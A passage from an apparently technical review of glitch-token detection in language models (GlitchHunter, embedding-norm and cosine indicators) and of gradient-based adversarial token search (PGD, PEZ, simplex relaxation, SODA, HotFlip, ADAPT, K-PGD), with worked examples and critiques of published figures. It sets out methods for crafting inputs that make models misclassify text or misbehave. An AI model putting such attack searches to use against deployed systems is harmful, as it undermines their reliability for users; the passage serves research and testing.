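| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.60% | 37.53% / 15.10% | 100% / 59.09% |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.85% | 60.54% / 11.32% | 100% / 79.83% |

Precision averages 99.44% over the eight models, and seven of them reach 100%. The paper's list of contributions mistakenly presents this average as a maximum ("up to 99.44% precision"). Recall averages 63.20%, so the program misses more than a third of the anomalous tokens on average.

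The perfect precision is hard to explain from the published algorithm. The program keeps a cluster if one sampled token fails, then outputs all of the cluster's tokens, including those it never tested. Some of them should be normal. A final test of every surviving token would remove these, but the algorithm doesn't include one. The baselines propose tokens without testing them on the model, so their low precision is weak evidence about how useful they would be as a first step before testing.

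The savings are also smaller than the headline figures. Li and colleagues say in their introduction that GlitchHunter reduces queries by 73.40%, but in their results this figure is the reduction in tokens processed, which fell from an average of 2.03 million to 0.54 million. They also report an 80.22% saving in time, from an average of 364 minutes 54 seconds to 72 minutes 41 seconds. However, the eight times in their table average 82 minutes 41 seconds, which makes the saving about 77%.

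Testing tokens at random is a fairer comparison. Testing a random 26.6% of a vocabulary will find about 26.6% of its anomalous tokens, with no false positives. GlitchHunter finds 63.20% by processing the same number of tokens, which is about 2.4 times as many.

The crude k-means baseline may do better than that. Dividing the number of anomalous tokens in the central group by the group's precision gives the group's approximate size, which is about 665 tokens for GPT-2 small, or 1.3% of the vocabulary. Testing only those tokens would find 41% of the anomalous ones. GlitchHunter found 59%, but it processed 29% as many tokens as a full scan. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the central group contains about 5.9% of the vocabulary and 22% of the anomalous tokens, while GlitchHunter found 65% with 26% as much processing as a full scan. A fair comparison would test more k-means groups until both methods had used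 the same number of queries, but Li and colleagues didn't run one.

In all eight models, anomalous tokens are more common in the central group than in the whole vocabulary, by a factor of about 2.5 in ChatGLM2-6B and 45 in GPT-2 XL. The GPT-2 XL result is puzzling because *SolidGoldMagikarp II* found the anomalous tokens of GPT-2 XL far from the centroid. The two findings might be compatible if the "center" in the baseline is the origin, not the average embedding.

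ChatGLM2-6B is the only model where GlitchHunter flagged normal tokens. Li and colleagues argue that its tokens are packed more densely because its vocabulary is half the size of ChatGLM-6B's. This explanation is doubtful, since fewer points in a space with the same number of dimensions would normally lie farther apart.

### Measuring length and direction

Land and Bartolo give each token a score, called an indicator, instead of looking for clusters. The score is based on what training should do to the embedding of a token that never occurs in the training data. The choice of indicator depends on whether the model uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings.

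For models with separate matrices, the indicator is the length of the input embedding:

‖eᵢ‖ = √(eᵢ₁² + eᵢ₂² + … + eᵢd²)

where d is the number of dimensions. Tokens with the shortest embeddings are the most suspicious, because weight decay has shrunk them or because they never grew from small starting values. This requires nothing except the matrix. It also leaves out control tokens that occur only in inputs, since their input rows have received normal training.

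For models with a shared matrix, length is a less direct guide because output training changes the row as well. That training pushes the rows of all absent tokens in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo measure direction instead. They collect a set T of entries that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as placeholders, rows beyond the end of the tokenizer's vocabulary and the bytes that UTF-8 doesn't use. They average the output rows of these entries,

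u_ref = (1/|T|) Σ uᵢ, summed over all i in T,

and compute the cosine distance from every row to this average:

Cᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

The distance depends only on direction. If u_ref is (3, 4), the row (6, 8) has distance 0 although it is twice as long, and the row (4, −3), at a right angle to u_ref, has distance 1. A small distance marks a token as suspicious.

Using known untrained rows as the reference avoids the problem with GPT-2, because it doesn't matter whether their group is near the centroid, as in GPT-2 small, or far from it, as in GPT-2 XL. However, someone has to choose the reference rows by hand.

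The length indicator depends on how the developers applied weight decay, and they often don't document this well. The first version of OLMo applied none to its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output rows, even though the model has separate matrices. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay affects only the rows that a training step uses. The rows of absent tokens therefore don't shrink to zero, but they are still short enough for the indicator to work.

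The best check comes from OLMo v1.7, whose developers supplied counts of how often each token occurred in training. All the indicators correlate strongly with these counts, for both common and rare tokens. They also predict behaviour. Of the 993 most suspicious tokens, 17.6% failed the strict repetition test, compared with about 0.03% of the rest. Failures are much more concentrated among these tokens than in the k-means groups, although the comparison is loose because the models and tests differ.

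### Inside the cloud or at its edge

The discovery of odd tokens near the centroid led to an explanation for their failures. *explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random*, a post on LessWrong, proposes the "Interior Conjecture", which holds that tokens that a model cannot output lie inside the convex hull of the token embeddings. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points.

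If a token's output row lies inside the hull of the others, the model can never prefer that token. The row is then a weighted average of other rows, uᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼuⱼ, with weights λⱼ that are never negative and add up to 1. Since the score of each entry is its row's dot product with the final vector h,

zᵢ = uᵢ · h = Σⱼ λⱼ(uⱼ · h) = Σⱼ λⱼzⱼ ≤ max zⱼ

The token's score is an average of other tokens' scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. For any prompt, then, some other token scores at least as high, so the token's probability can never be above 50%.

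At least one famous token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", is an exception to this limit. The reader who filled a paragraph with it got GPT-2 to predict it with a probability above 99%, so its row in that model cannot lie inside the hull of the other rows.

Being near the centroid is also a much weaker property than being inside the hull. A point just above the middle of a flat triangle is close to the average of the corners but outside the triangle. In 768 dimensions, there are many more directions in which a point near the centroid can lie outside the hull. For models with separate input and output matrices, the argument applies to the output rows, so the position of " SolidGoldMagikarp" among GPT-J's input embeddings is irrelevant to it.

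Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) study embedding geometry more rigorously in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. They test whether the embeddings around a given token form a smooth surface by counting how many tokens lie within distance r of that token. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, this number grows roughly as rᵈ, so a plot of its logarithm against log r is a straight line with slope d. A change of slope means the surface is irregular or sharply curved near the token.

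They also test a looser hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as r grows but fails if the slope rises. The slope falls, for example, on a narrow strip of paper. The area of paper inside a small circle grows as r², but once the circle is wider than the strip, that area grows only as r.

At a significance level of 0.001, the smooth-surface hypothesis fails for 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma-7B, 40 in Mistral-7B and 54 in Pythia-6.9B. The looser hypothesis fails for a few tokens in every model except Pythia. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) had already estimated that the embeddings in GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B form several pieces with different dimensions.

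These tests don't measure whether a token lies in the interior or at the edge, so they cannot support the claim that most glitch tokens lie in the interior. On a conference poster about the work, Dey and Chiang (2025) say that irregular neighbourhoods "may explain" glitch tokens, among other things, but their paper leaves experiments on the models' responses to future work.

There is some reason to doubt that irregular tokens and anomalous tokens are closely connected. The tokens that violate the looser hypothesis include "affect" and "monitor", ordinary words that can be nouns or verbs, and Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings cause some of the irregularities. Llemma and Mistral also have identical vocabularies but different irregular tokens, which suggests that training also affects which tokens are irregular. To establish a link, someone would have to compare irregular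 tokens with ordinary tokens of similar frequency on a repetition test.

### Why candidates still need a test

Tight clusters can have causes other than too little training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examined the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found clusters of ethically concerning vocabulary along the directions in which the rows vary most. It attributes these clusters to tokens that occur together very often in the training text, whereas under-trained tokens rarely appear there. A search for tight clusters could pick up both kinds.

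Plots of clusters can also mislead. Li and colleagues based their claim that glitch tokens form clusters on a plot of Llama-2-7B-chat's embeddings, made with UMAP, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two. Robinson and colleagues point out that UMAP fits a smooth structure even to data that have none, and that its creators advise against relying on it for the overall layout. The k-means results are better evidence because they come from counting failures.

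Even a good indicator only ranks tokens, without showing where the faulty ones end. Land and Bartolo tested about 2% of each vocabulary, and the share of candidates that failed ranged from 6 of 1,280 in Jamba v0.1 to 2,450 of 2,966 (83%) in Qwen1.5 32B. With a failure rate that high, Qwen probably has many more faulty tokens just below the cut-off. A tester can work down the list in batches until the failure rate falls to that of ordinary tokens.

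## Taking a gradient step and projecting it onto a valid token

We can flag a token as suspicious from the length and direction of its embedding, without running the model. A gradient adds information about how the model responds to the token in a particular prompt. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this information to move from one token to another, alternating between taking a gradient step and projecting the result onto a valid token.

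### One round of PGD

Let L be the loss, a number that the search tries to lower. To make a classifier mislabel a film review, L can be the logarithm of the probability of the right label. The search starts from the embedding x of one token in the review and repeats three operations:

1. Run the model on the review and compute g = ∇L(x), the gradient of the loss with respect to x.
2. Move against the gradient to u = x − ηg, where η is the step size.
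3. Project u onto the vocabulary by taking the embedding e with the smallest distance ‖e − u‖. This is the new x.

If the search may change several tokens, each one has its own gradient and its own projection.

In the review example, the right label stays the same as long as the new word doesn't change the review's meaning. When the goal is to find tokens that a model cannot repeat, the right answer changes with the input, so the loss needs more care. Suppose the search starts from " cat" and lowers the probability that the model answers " cat". Switching to " dog" achieves this because the model now correctly repeats " dog", but the gradient was computed with " cat" as the right answer. A loss based on entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a particular answer.

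### Four tokens and two kinds of distance

As an example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with two-dimensional embeddings: A (1, 0), B (0.8, 0.6), C (0, 1) and D (0.1, 0.1). The first three embeddings have length 1. D's has length 0.14, and is short like that of an under-trained token in a model with separate input and output matrices. The search starts at A, where the gradient is (0.5, −1).

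With a step size of 0.1, u is (0.95, 0.1). This point is 0.11 from A and 0.52 from B, so the projection returns A. The input hasn't changed, so the next gradient is the same and the search is stuck. A stalled search is easy to recognise because the token and the loss stop changing.

With a step size of 0.8, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the token chosen depends on how "nearest" is measured. The Euclidean distance from u is 0.28 to B, 0.63 to C, 0.86 to D and 0.89 to A, so the projection picks B. Many programs instead pick the token with the highest cosine similarity, which compares only directions. The cosine similarity with u is 0.99 for D and 0.96 for B, so the projection picks D, although D is about three times as far from u as B is.

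| Step size | Euclidean distance picks | Cosine similarity picks |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.29 | A | A |
| 0.29 to 0.60 | B | B |
| 0.60 to 1.00 | B | D |
| 1.00 to 1.09 | C | D |
| above 1.09 | C | C |

Euclidean projection never reaches D from this starting point, but it could if the step ended near the origin. For example, if the gradient at A were (0.7, −0.3), a step of size 1 would end at (0.3, 0.3), and both rules would pick D. More generally, a token with an embedding close to zero is nearest to u when u · e < ‖e‖²/2 for every other token embedding e, so u must reach less than halfway along each of them. Since u starts at x, the step has to cancel more than half of x.

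The choice of distance therefore affects whether a search finds tokens with short embeddings, which are often under-trained. Cosine similarity selects them as easily as any others, but the direction of an untrained embedding comes mostly from its random starting values, so reaching a particular one is partly luck. Euclidean projection has a different problem in GPT-J, where 27 odd tokens lie within 0.064 of the centroid and so at most 0.13 from each other. If a step ends near them, a tiny difference in distance determines which one is selected, and the other 26 still need testing.

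The two rules agree if all embeddings have the same length. *K-PGD*, a paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, defines the projection with Euclidean distance but uses cosine similarity in its algorithm, after rescaling every embedding to length 1. GPT-2's real embeddings vary in length. In the example, rescaling would stretch D about sevenfold, to (0.71, 0.71), but the model still receives (0.1, 0.1) when D appears in a prompt.

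### What the step size does

Expanding the squared distance shows what Euclidean projection optimises:

‖e − u‖² = ‖e − x‖² + 2η g · (e − x) + η²‖g‖²

The last term is the same for every token. Dividing the rest by 2η shows that the projection picks the token with the smallest value of

g · (e − x) + ‖e − x‖² / (2η)

The first term estimates, to first order, how much the loss changes when e replaces x. The second penalizes distance. At η = 0.8, the sum is −0.70 + 0.25 = −0.45 for B, −1.50 + 1.25 = −0.25 for C and −0.55 + 0.51 = −0.04 for D. Staying at A gives 0. If the step size is small enough, the penalty outweighs the estimated drop in loss for every other token, so the token stays the same. Distance has almost no effect on the choice when the step size is large.

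*K-PGD* proves that, with a small enough step size, exact PGD never raises the loss and its moves eventually become arbitrarily short. In a finite vocabulary, any nonzero move is at least as long as the distance between the two closest tokens. The theorem therefore guarantees that the search eventually stops, but it may stop on the token where it started.

### An early attack on text classifiers

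In 2022, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, used PGD to make GPT-2 misclassify text. They first trained copies of GPT-2 to sort news stories by topic (the AG News dataset), rate Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They then searched for small changes to the text that produced a wrong label, using the loss

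L = log p(right label) + α Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖

where rᵢ is the change in token i's embedding and α sets how much changes cost. The sum uses lengths, not squared lengths. Changing one token by 2 therefore costs as much as changing two tokens by 1 each, whereas with squares it would cost twice as much. This makes the search more willing to concentrate its changes in a few tokens and leave the rest alone.

The program updates all the embeddings at once, then projects each one onto the token with the highest cosine similarity. (The printed formula takes the lowest, but the text makes clear that it should be the highest.) The program starts with a large α, which permits few changes, and lowers it only if the search fails.

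The table compares the results with those of GBDA, the method from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), which searches over probabilities for each token. Similarity measures how close in meaning the changed text is to the original, according to a separate language model.

| Text changed | Accuracy before | After PGD | After GBDA | Similarity, PGD / GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
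| News stories | 94.8% | 0.4% | 6.6% | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| MNLI, first sentence | 81.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.85 / 0.82 |
| MNLI, second sentence | 81.7% | 1.3% | 11.0% | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 0.87 / 0.94 |

PGD lowers accuracy more than GBDA in three of the four rows, but GBDA stays closer to the original meaning in those three. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also show that raising α makes their attack succeed less often but preserves more of the meaning. The differences in the table may therefore reflect how each method balances attack success against preserving meaning more than how well it searches.

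One Yelp review gives a restaurant "5 stars for history, 0 for food quality". Changing the 0 to a 1 switched the prediction from negative, with 99.9% confidence, to positive, with 96.5% confidence. The new prediction is clearly wrong, since the review is still negative.

The MNLI example is less convincing. The first sentence is about an amphitheatre that stages rock concerts in summer, and the second says that most rock concerts take place there. GPT-2 correctly predicted that the second does not follow from the first. After the search changed "Most" to "Many", GPT-2 predicted that it does follow, which is arguably correct. The search relies on the correct label staying the same, which similar embeddings don't guarantee.

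The replacements in these examples are ordinary tokens ("1", "Many", "PC"), so they don't point to faulty vocabulary entries.

### When the search goes round in circles

PGD can also jump back and forth between the same tokens. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line and the loss is (x − 0.5)². The gradient is −1 at the first token and +1 at the second. With a step size of 0.8, the search moves from 0 to 0.8, which projects to 1, and then from 1 to 0.2, which projects to 0. It repeats these two steps forever. Cycling appears in a log as a repeating sequence of tokens and losses.

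Sadrizadeh and colleagues handle both stalling and cycling by keeping a list of every sentence the search has produced. If the projected sentence is new, the search continues from its embeddings. Otherwise, it continues from the unprojected point, so small steps can add up. In the four-token example, three accumulated steps of 0.1 along the same gradient reach (0.85, 0.3), which projects to B.

Another method, PEZ, always keeps the unprojected point. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) describes PEZ as computing the gradient at the nearest real token and applying it to the unprojected point. Small steps add up here too, and every gradient comes from an input that a user could type. PEZ can still cycle, because two neighbouring tokens can have gradients that point towards each other. Restarting from other tokens or varying the step size may help.

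### Pulling the vector towards real tokens

Instead of projecting after every step, a search can let the embedding move freely and add a penalty for being far from real tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins used this approach to construct prompts that make GPT-2 produce a chosen next token. In a comment on their post, Rumbelow describes the method:

1. Start from the centroids of token clusters, or from points close to the target token.
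2. Use gradient descent to make the target a more probable output.
3. Keep every embedding at length 1 and penalise its distance from the nearest real token.

The post reports running the search for the target " girl" many times from different random starts and counting which tokens appeared in the results. Counting across runs helps separate tokens the model associates with the target from tokens that one run happened to reach. The post compares the generated prompts with hand-written ones, but not with prompts from other search methods.

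The strength of the penalty plays much the same role as the step size in PGD. Suppose the penalty is, for simplicity, λ times the squared distance, and the gradient g of the loss is constant near the starting token x. The embedding then settles where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, at x − g/(2λ), which is where a PGD step of size 1/(2λ) would end. With λ = 10, a search starting at A settles at (0.975, 0.05) and stays there. With λ = 1, it moves toward (0.75, 0.5), which is closer to B, so B becomes the nearest token before the search reaches that point.

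A strong penalty therefore makes the search stall, while a weak one lets the embedding settle between tokens, where the loss can be low even though no token has that vector. The loss then jumps when the program replaces the vector with a real token. In the two-token line example, free descent finds the point 0.5 with a loss of 0, but both tokens have a loss of 0.25. A large distance between the vector and the nearest token is a warning sign of this jump. One remedy is to start with a weak penalty and strengthen it gradually, measuring the loss on real tokens throughout.

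Rescaling embeddings to length 1 may introduce another error. Rumbelow and Watkins reported that rescaling gave better performance in prompt generation, but a commenter objected that GPT-2's embeddings differ so much in length that rescaling them would presumably break the model. Both points could be correct, because a sphere may be easier to search even though the model responds differently to the rescaled vectors. The loss therefore has to be measured after putting the original embeddings back.

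### Mixing tokens

A third approach lets each position contain a mixture of tokens. A one-hot vector represents a single token as a list with one number per vocabulary entry, with 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Multiplying this list by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) allows any list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, such as 40% of one token and 60% of another. The set of all such lists is called the simplex.

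A gradient step usually leaves the simplex, so the program projects the list back onto it. It subtracts the same amount ψ from every weight and sets negative results to zero:

pᵢ = max(sᵢ − ψ, 0)

where sᵢ is the weight after the gradient step, and the program chooses ψ so that the new weights add up to 1.

In the four-token example, the gradient for each weight is the dot product of that token's embedding with g, which gives 0.5 for A, −0.2 for B, −1 for C and −0.05 for D. A step of size 0.8 from pure A produces the weights (0.6, 0.16, 0.8, 0.04), which sum to 1.6. Projection here means moving to the nearest permitted mixture, which is usually not a single token. With ψ = 0.2, it gives (0.4, 0, 0.6, 0), or 40% A and 60% C.

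Setting weights to exactly zero also narrows the search. In one run by Geisler and colleagues, the number of tokens with a positive weight fell from about 65,000 to about 10 per position. They also relax token insertion and deletion, using a number between 0 and 1 to control how much the model's attention layers use each position.

The main danger is again that the loss is low for a mixture of tokens but rises when the program switches to real tokens. An equal mixture of the two tokens on the line has an embedding of 0.5 and a loss of 0, although neither token has a low loss alone. Geisler and colleagues note that effective real sequences seem much harder to find than effective mixtures, and they take three precautions.

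First, they limit how spread out the mixture can be, as measured by 1 − Σpᵢ². This is a form of entropy that equals 0 for a single token and 0.48 for the mixture of 40% A and 60% C. If the limit were 0.32, the projection would push the mixture away from an equal split until it reached 20% A and 80% C. (As printed, the condition in their pseudocode leaves spread-out mixtures alone and evens out concentrated ones, so the inequality is probably reversed.)

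Second, after every step the search takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting sequence of real tokens, and saves the best sequence so far, so the final answer is always one it has tested. Third, if the search goes too long without finding a better sequence, it returns to the best one and continues from there.

Plotting both losses shows this failure. If the mixtures' loss keeps falling while the real sequences' loss stays flat, the search is improving inputs that cannot exist. Tightening the entropy limit should bring the two losses closer together, but it may also leave the search stuck on its current tokens.

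### A search with a known answer

When a search for a misleading input finds nothing, either the method failed or no such input exists. Skapars and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using a task with a known solution. They feed a model a random sequence of tokens, record its output, and then search for the sequence from the output alone.

Their method, SODA, also uses mixtures, but it stores an unrestricted number for every token and converts these numbers into weights with the same formula that turns scores into probabilities. It needs no projection because the formula always gives positive weights that add up to 1, though this means no weight can reach exactly zero. To keep the search from settling too early, SODA shrinks the stored numbers slightly at every step and periodically clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients. If that isn't enough, it restarts from random values. After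 each step, it checks whether the highest-weighted real tokens reproduce the output.

On TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, SODA recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens exactly, about four times as many as the next-best method. The success rate depends heavily on length:

| Length of hidden input | TinyStories-33M | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
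| 1 token | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 3 tokens | 100.0% | 99.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 tokens | 98.5% | 93.7% | 42.4% |
| 7 tokens | 86.7% | 29.4% | 2.9% |
| 10 tokens | 13.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Trying every token in the vocabulary would also find a single-token solution, so the near-perfect results in the first row mostly confirm that the method works. For ten tokens, SODA almost always fails in GPT-2 small even though a solution exists. A failed search over many positions is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the weakness being searched for.

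### Ranking swaps without moving

HotFlip, a method from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, never leaves the set of valid inputs. It uses the gradient only to estimate which swap would change the loss most. Ebrahimi and colleagues worked mainly with a news classifier that reads single characters, and they wanted to raise its prediction error J. They write the estimated effect of replacing character a with character b as

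ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

where x⁽ᵃ⁾ and x⁽ᵇ⁾ are the entries for a and b in the one-hot vector at that position. For tokens, each derivative is the dot product of the token's embedding with the gradient g, so the estimate becomes

ΔJ ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this version to choose token replacements. It is the first term in the PGD formula above, without the distance penalty.

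HotFlip's appeal is its speed. A 43-token news story, the average length in AG News, allows about 2.2 million single-token swaps with GPT-2's vocabulary. Testing each swap would take a separate run of the model, while HotFlip ranks them all after one forward and one backward pass. To make several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues keep the ten most promising texts, compute new gradients for each and repeat.

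This worked very well with single characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed the classifier's answer from "World" (57%) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). The search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When the required confidence was 50%, successful searches changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

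The estimates are less reliable for distant tokens. A first-order estimate is linear, so doubling the distance moved in the same direction doubles the predicted improvement. In the four-token example, where the aim is to lower the loss, the predicted changes are −0.7 for B, −1.5 for C and −0.55 for D. HotFlip therefore picks C, the farthest of the three.

Now suppose the loss also curves upwards, so that the true change is the estimate plus the squared distance. Swapping A for B still lowers the loss, by 0.3, but D raises it by 0.27, and C, the top-ranked swap, raises it the most, by 0.5. When this happens in a real search, the predicted improvement is large but the measured loss changes little or even rises.

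Tokens with short embeddings cause a separate problem. If e_b is almost zero, the estimate is close to −e_a · g whichever of these tokens b is. The gradient may show that removing most of the current embedding would help, but it barely distinguishes these tokens from one another.

The usual remedy is to treat the ranking as a shortlist and run the model on the best candidates. Another is to allow only swaps between nearby tokens, as GlitchMiner does when it applies its estimates to a token's neighbours. Ebrahimi and colleagues similarly required a cosine similarity above 0.8 in a version of HotFlip that swaps whole words. They wanted to preserve meaning, but the rule also limits the distance between the swapped embeddings. Two embeddings of length 1 are 0.63 apart at a similarity of 0.8 and 1.41 apart at a right angle. Together with restrictions on grammar, the rule left so few options that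 the method produced only 41 successful examples, or 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

### How well gradients predict a swap

Recent measurements suggest that first-order estimates can be accurate for changes inside a model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) replaced internal vectors in several language models with vectors from other inputs. The first-order estimates differed from the measured effects by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. Gemma-2-9B, which compresses its final scores with a curved function, was the main exception.

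*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested a different change, shrinking the internal vector of one token at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on eight worked solutions to school maths problems. For the quarter of cases with the largest effects, the median effect stayed within about 10% of the first-order prediction. This is relevant to swaps to tokens with short embeddings, which also remove most of a vector. But errors in individual cases could still be large, and a swap at the input passes through every layer of the model.

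Neither experiment replaced one input token with another, so HotFlip's errors may not be as small. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) ran a more relevant test in *ADAPT*, searching for ten-token prompts that strongly activate chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal vectors that tends to respond to one property of the text. They found that the starting prompt strongly affected whether a gradient-guided search succeeded, and that searches running in parallel often ended with very different losses.

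ADAPT finds its starting prompts without gradients. At each step, it then chooses with equal probability between a gradient-guided swap and a swap to a token to which the model assigns high probability. For the gradient-guided swaps, it samples from the 512 best-ranked tokens and measures the actual effect of each candidate. ADAPT consistently beat GCG, which uses gradient-guided swaps throughout. This suggests that gradients are more useful when combined with other sources of candidates, but ADAPT also uses better starting prompts and keeps a more varied set of candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate how accurate the gradients are.

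*Whose Effect Is It?* argues that a gradient computed halfway along a change should usually give a more accurate estimate than one computed at the start. In the curved four-token example, the halfway gradient between A and C is (−0.5, 0), which gives exactly the correct rise of 0.5. For token swaps, however, this method would require a forward and a backward pass for every candidate, while making the swap and running the model takes one forward pass and gives the true loss.

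These estimates are easy to check before anyone relies on them. A tester can draw a few hundred replacement tokens at random, compute the predicted change for each from a single gradient, and measure the real changes. If the rankings by predicted and real change hardly agree, choosing candidates by gradient is little better than choosing at random. Repeating the comparison separately for near tokens, distant tokens and tokens with short embeddings would show where the estimates stop being useful in that model.

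## Speeding up the projection with k-means

Each round of PGD ends with a projection, which compares the point u with every token embedding. In GPT-2 that takes 50,257 comparisons per position, most of them with tokens far from u. *K-PGD* proposes clustering the embeddings once, before the search begins, and then comparing u only with the tokens in the few clusters that best match it. The paper tests this on attacks that try to make GPT-2 misclassify reviews and similar texts, not on finding anomalous tokens.

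The public copy is the anonymous version submitted to ICLR 2026, still labeled "Under review". ICLR (2026) had finished selecting papers by the end of March. Authors had withdrawn 5,042 of the 19,525 valid submissions, so a paper can leave the process without a decision. It is safest to treat K-PGD's results as unreviewed.

### Cluster once, then search a few clusters

The preparation uses spherical k-means, a version of k-means that compares vectors only by direction. The program rescales every token embedding to length 1 and picks k of them at random as the starting centroids. It then assigns each embedding to the centroid with the highest cosine similarity and rescales each new centroid to length 1.

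Each round of the search then works as follows:

1. Take the usual gradient step to u and rescale the result to length 1, which gives û.
2. Score each cluster by the dot product of û with its centroid.
3. Keep the M clusters with the highest scores.
4. Among the tokens in those clusters, pick the one whose rescaled embedding has the highest dot product with û.

In the earlier four-token example, the tokens were A (1, 0), B (0.8, 0.6), C (0, 1) and D (0.1, 0.1), and rescaling stretches D to (0.71, 0.71). With k = 2, k-means can put A and B in one cluster, with its centroid at (0.95, 0.32), and C and D in the other, with its centroid at (0.38, 0.92). A step of size 0.8 from A ends at (0.6, 0.8). The second centroid has the higher score, so K-PGD with M = 1 searches only C and D and picks D, as a full cosine search would.

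A step of size 0.62 ends at (0.69, 0.62). The first centroid now scores higher, 0.917 to 0.902, so K-PGD picks B, which scores 0.996. It doesn't check D, which would have scored 0.999. The mistake is harmless here, but it shows that the cluster with the best centroid doesn't always contain the best token.

Clustering vectors to search them faster is an established technique. Kuffo, Hepkema and Boncz (2026), in *A Super Fast K-means for Indexing Vector Embeddings*, judge centroids by recall, the share of true nearest neighbours that a search through the clusters finds. A tester could judge K-PGD the same way, by collecting the points u from a real search and counting how often the shortlist contains the token that a full search would pick. *K-PGD* doesn't report this count or the value of M in its experiments.

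The result also depends on the random starting centroids. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) compared k-means clusterings of GPT-2's token embeddings and found that they agreed far more than expected by chance, but agreed less as the number of clusters grew. Two runs of K-PGD with the same settings can therefore build different shortlists for the same point.

### How many comparisons it saves

If all clusters are the same size, each contains V/k of the V tokens. A projection then compares û with k centroids and MV/k tokens:

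comparisons = k + MV/k

Adding clusters increases the first term and reduces the second. The derivative with respect to k is 1 − MV/k², which is zero at k = √(MV). For GPT-2 with M = 1, the best choice is about 224 clusters. A projection then takes about 448 comparisons, 112 times fewer than a full search. With M = 10, the best choice is about 709 clusters, and a projection takes only 35 times fewer comparisons than a full search.

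Real clusters differ in size, which reduces the saving. If one cluster held a tenth of GPT-2's vocabulary, a search that landed in it would need about 5,250 comparisons, and searches would probably land there often.

The experiments use many more clusters than the formula recommends for M = 1. They start with k = 2ᴷ clusters and vary K from 10 to 20:

| K | Clusters | Comparisons with M = 1 | Compared with a full search |
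|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (not tested) | 256 | 452 | 111 times fewer |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,073 | 47 times fewer |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4,108 | 12 times fewer |
| 14 | 16,384 | 16,387 | 3.1 times fewer |
| 15 | 32,768 | 32,770 | 1.5 times fewer |
| 16 | 65,536 | 65,537 | 1.3 times more |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,577 | 21 times more |

From K = 16 on, there are more clusters than tokens, so some clusters must be empty. The published algorithm has no rule for empty clusters, whose averages are undefined. If the program drops them, at most 50,257 clusters remain and the shortcut saves little or nothing. K = 10 would be the best choice only if M were about 21.

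The clustering also takes time. Each round of k-means compares every token with every centroid, which is as much work as k full projections. Twenty rounds with 224 clusters therefore take as much work as 4,480 full projections. A search that projects 43 positions per step would save that much work after about 105 steps. With 32,768 clusters, twenty rounds take as much work as 655,360 full projections, and each later projection saves only about a third of the work, so the program would have to make about 1.9 million projections to make up for the clustering.

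Many searches can share one clustering, so the time spent clustering matters less in a large experiment. Faster clustering would also help. Kuffo and colleagues report a k-means program that runs up to seven times faster on ordinary processors than the widely used libraries FAISS and Scikit-learn.

### Is projection the slow part?

*K-PGD* describes projection as the main bottleneck and "often more costly than gradient computation itself". Counting multiplications suggests otherwise.

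GPT-2 small's embeddings have 768 numbers, so a full projection takes 50,257 × 768 ≈ 39 million multiplications per position. To compute the gradient, the program runs the model forward and then works backward through the same layers. Each of the 12 layers has about 12 × 768² ≈ 7.1 million weights, which makes about 85 million in total. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication per position on the way forward and one on the way back, so the gradient takes about 170 million. (This leaves out the comparisons between positions in the attention layers, which add little for short texts.)

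Projection therefore accounts for about 19% of the work in each step. Even if it took no time, the search would run only 1.23 times as fast.

The projection accounts for a smaller share of the computation in larger models. For a model with 7 billion weights, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the projection takes 131 million multiplications and the gradient about 14 billion, so the projection adds about 1% to the gradient's computation. With a newer vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it would still add less than 4%.

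Projection also accounts for less of the computation when the search is allowed to change only a few tokens. To change one token in a 43-token news story, the program projects a single position but still has to run the whole story through the model. In GPT-2 small, running the story takes about 7.3 billion multiplications, and the projection adds about 0.5%.

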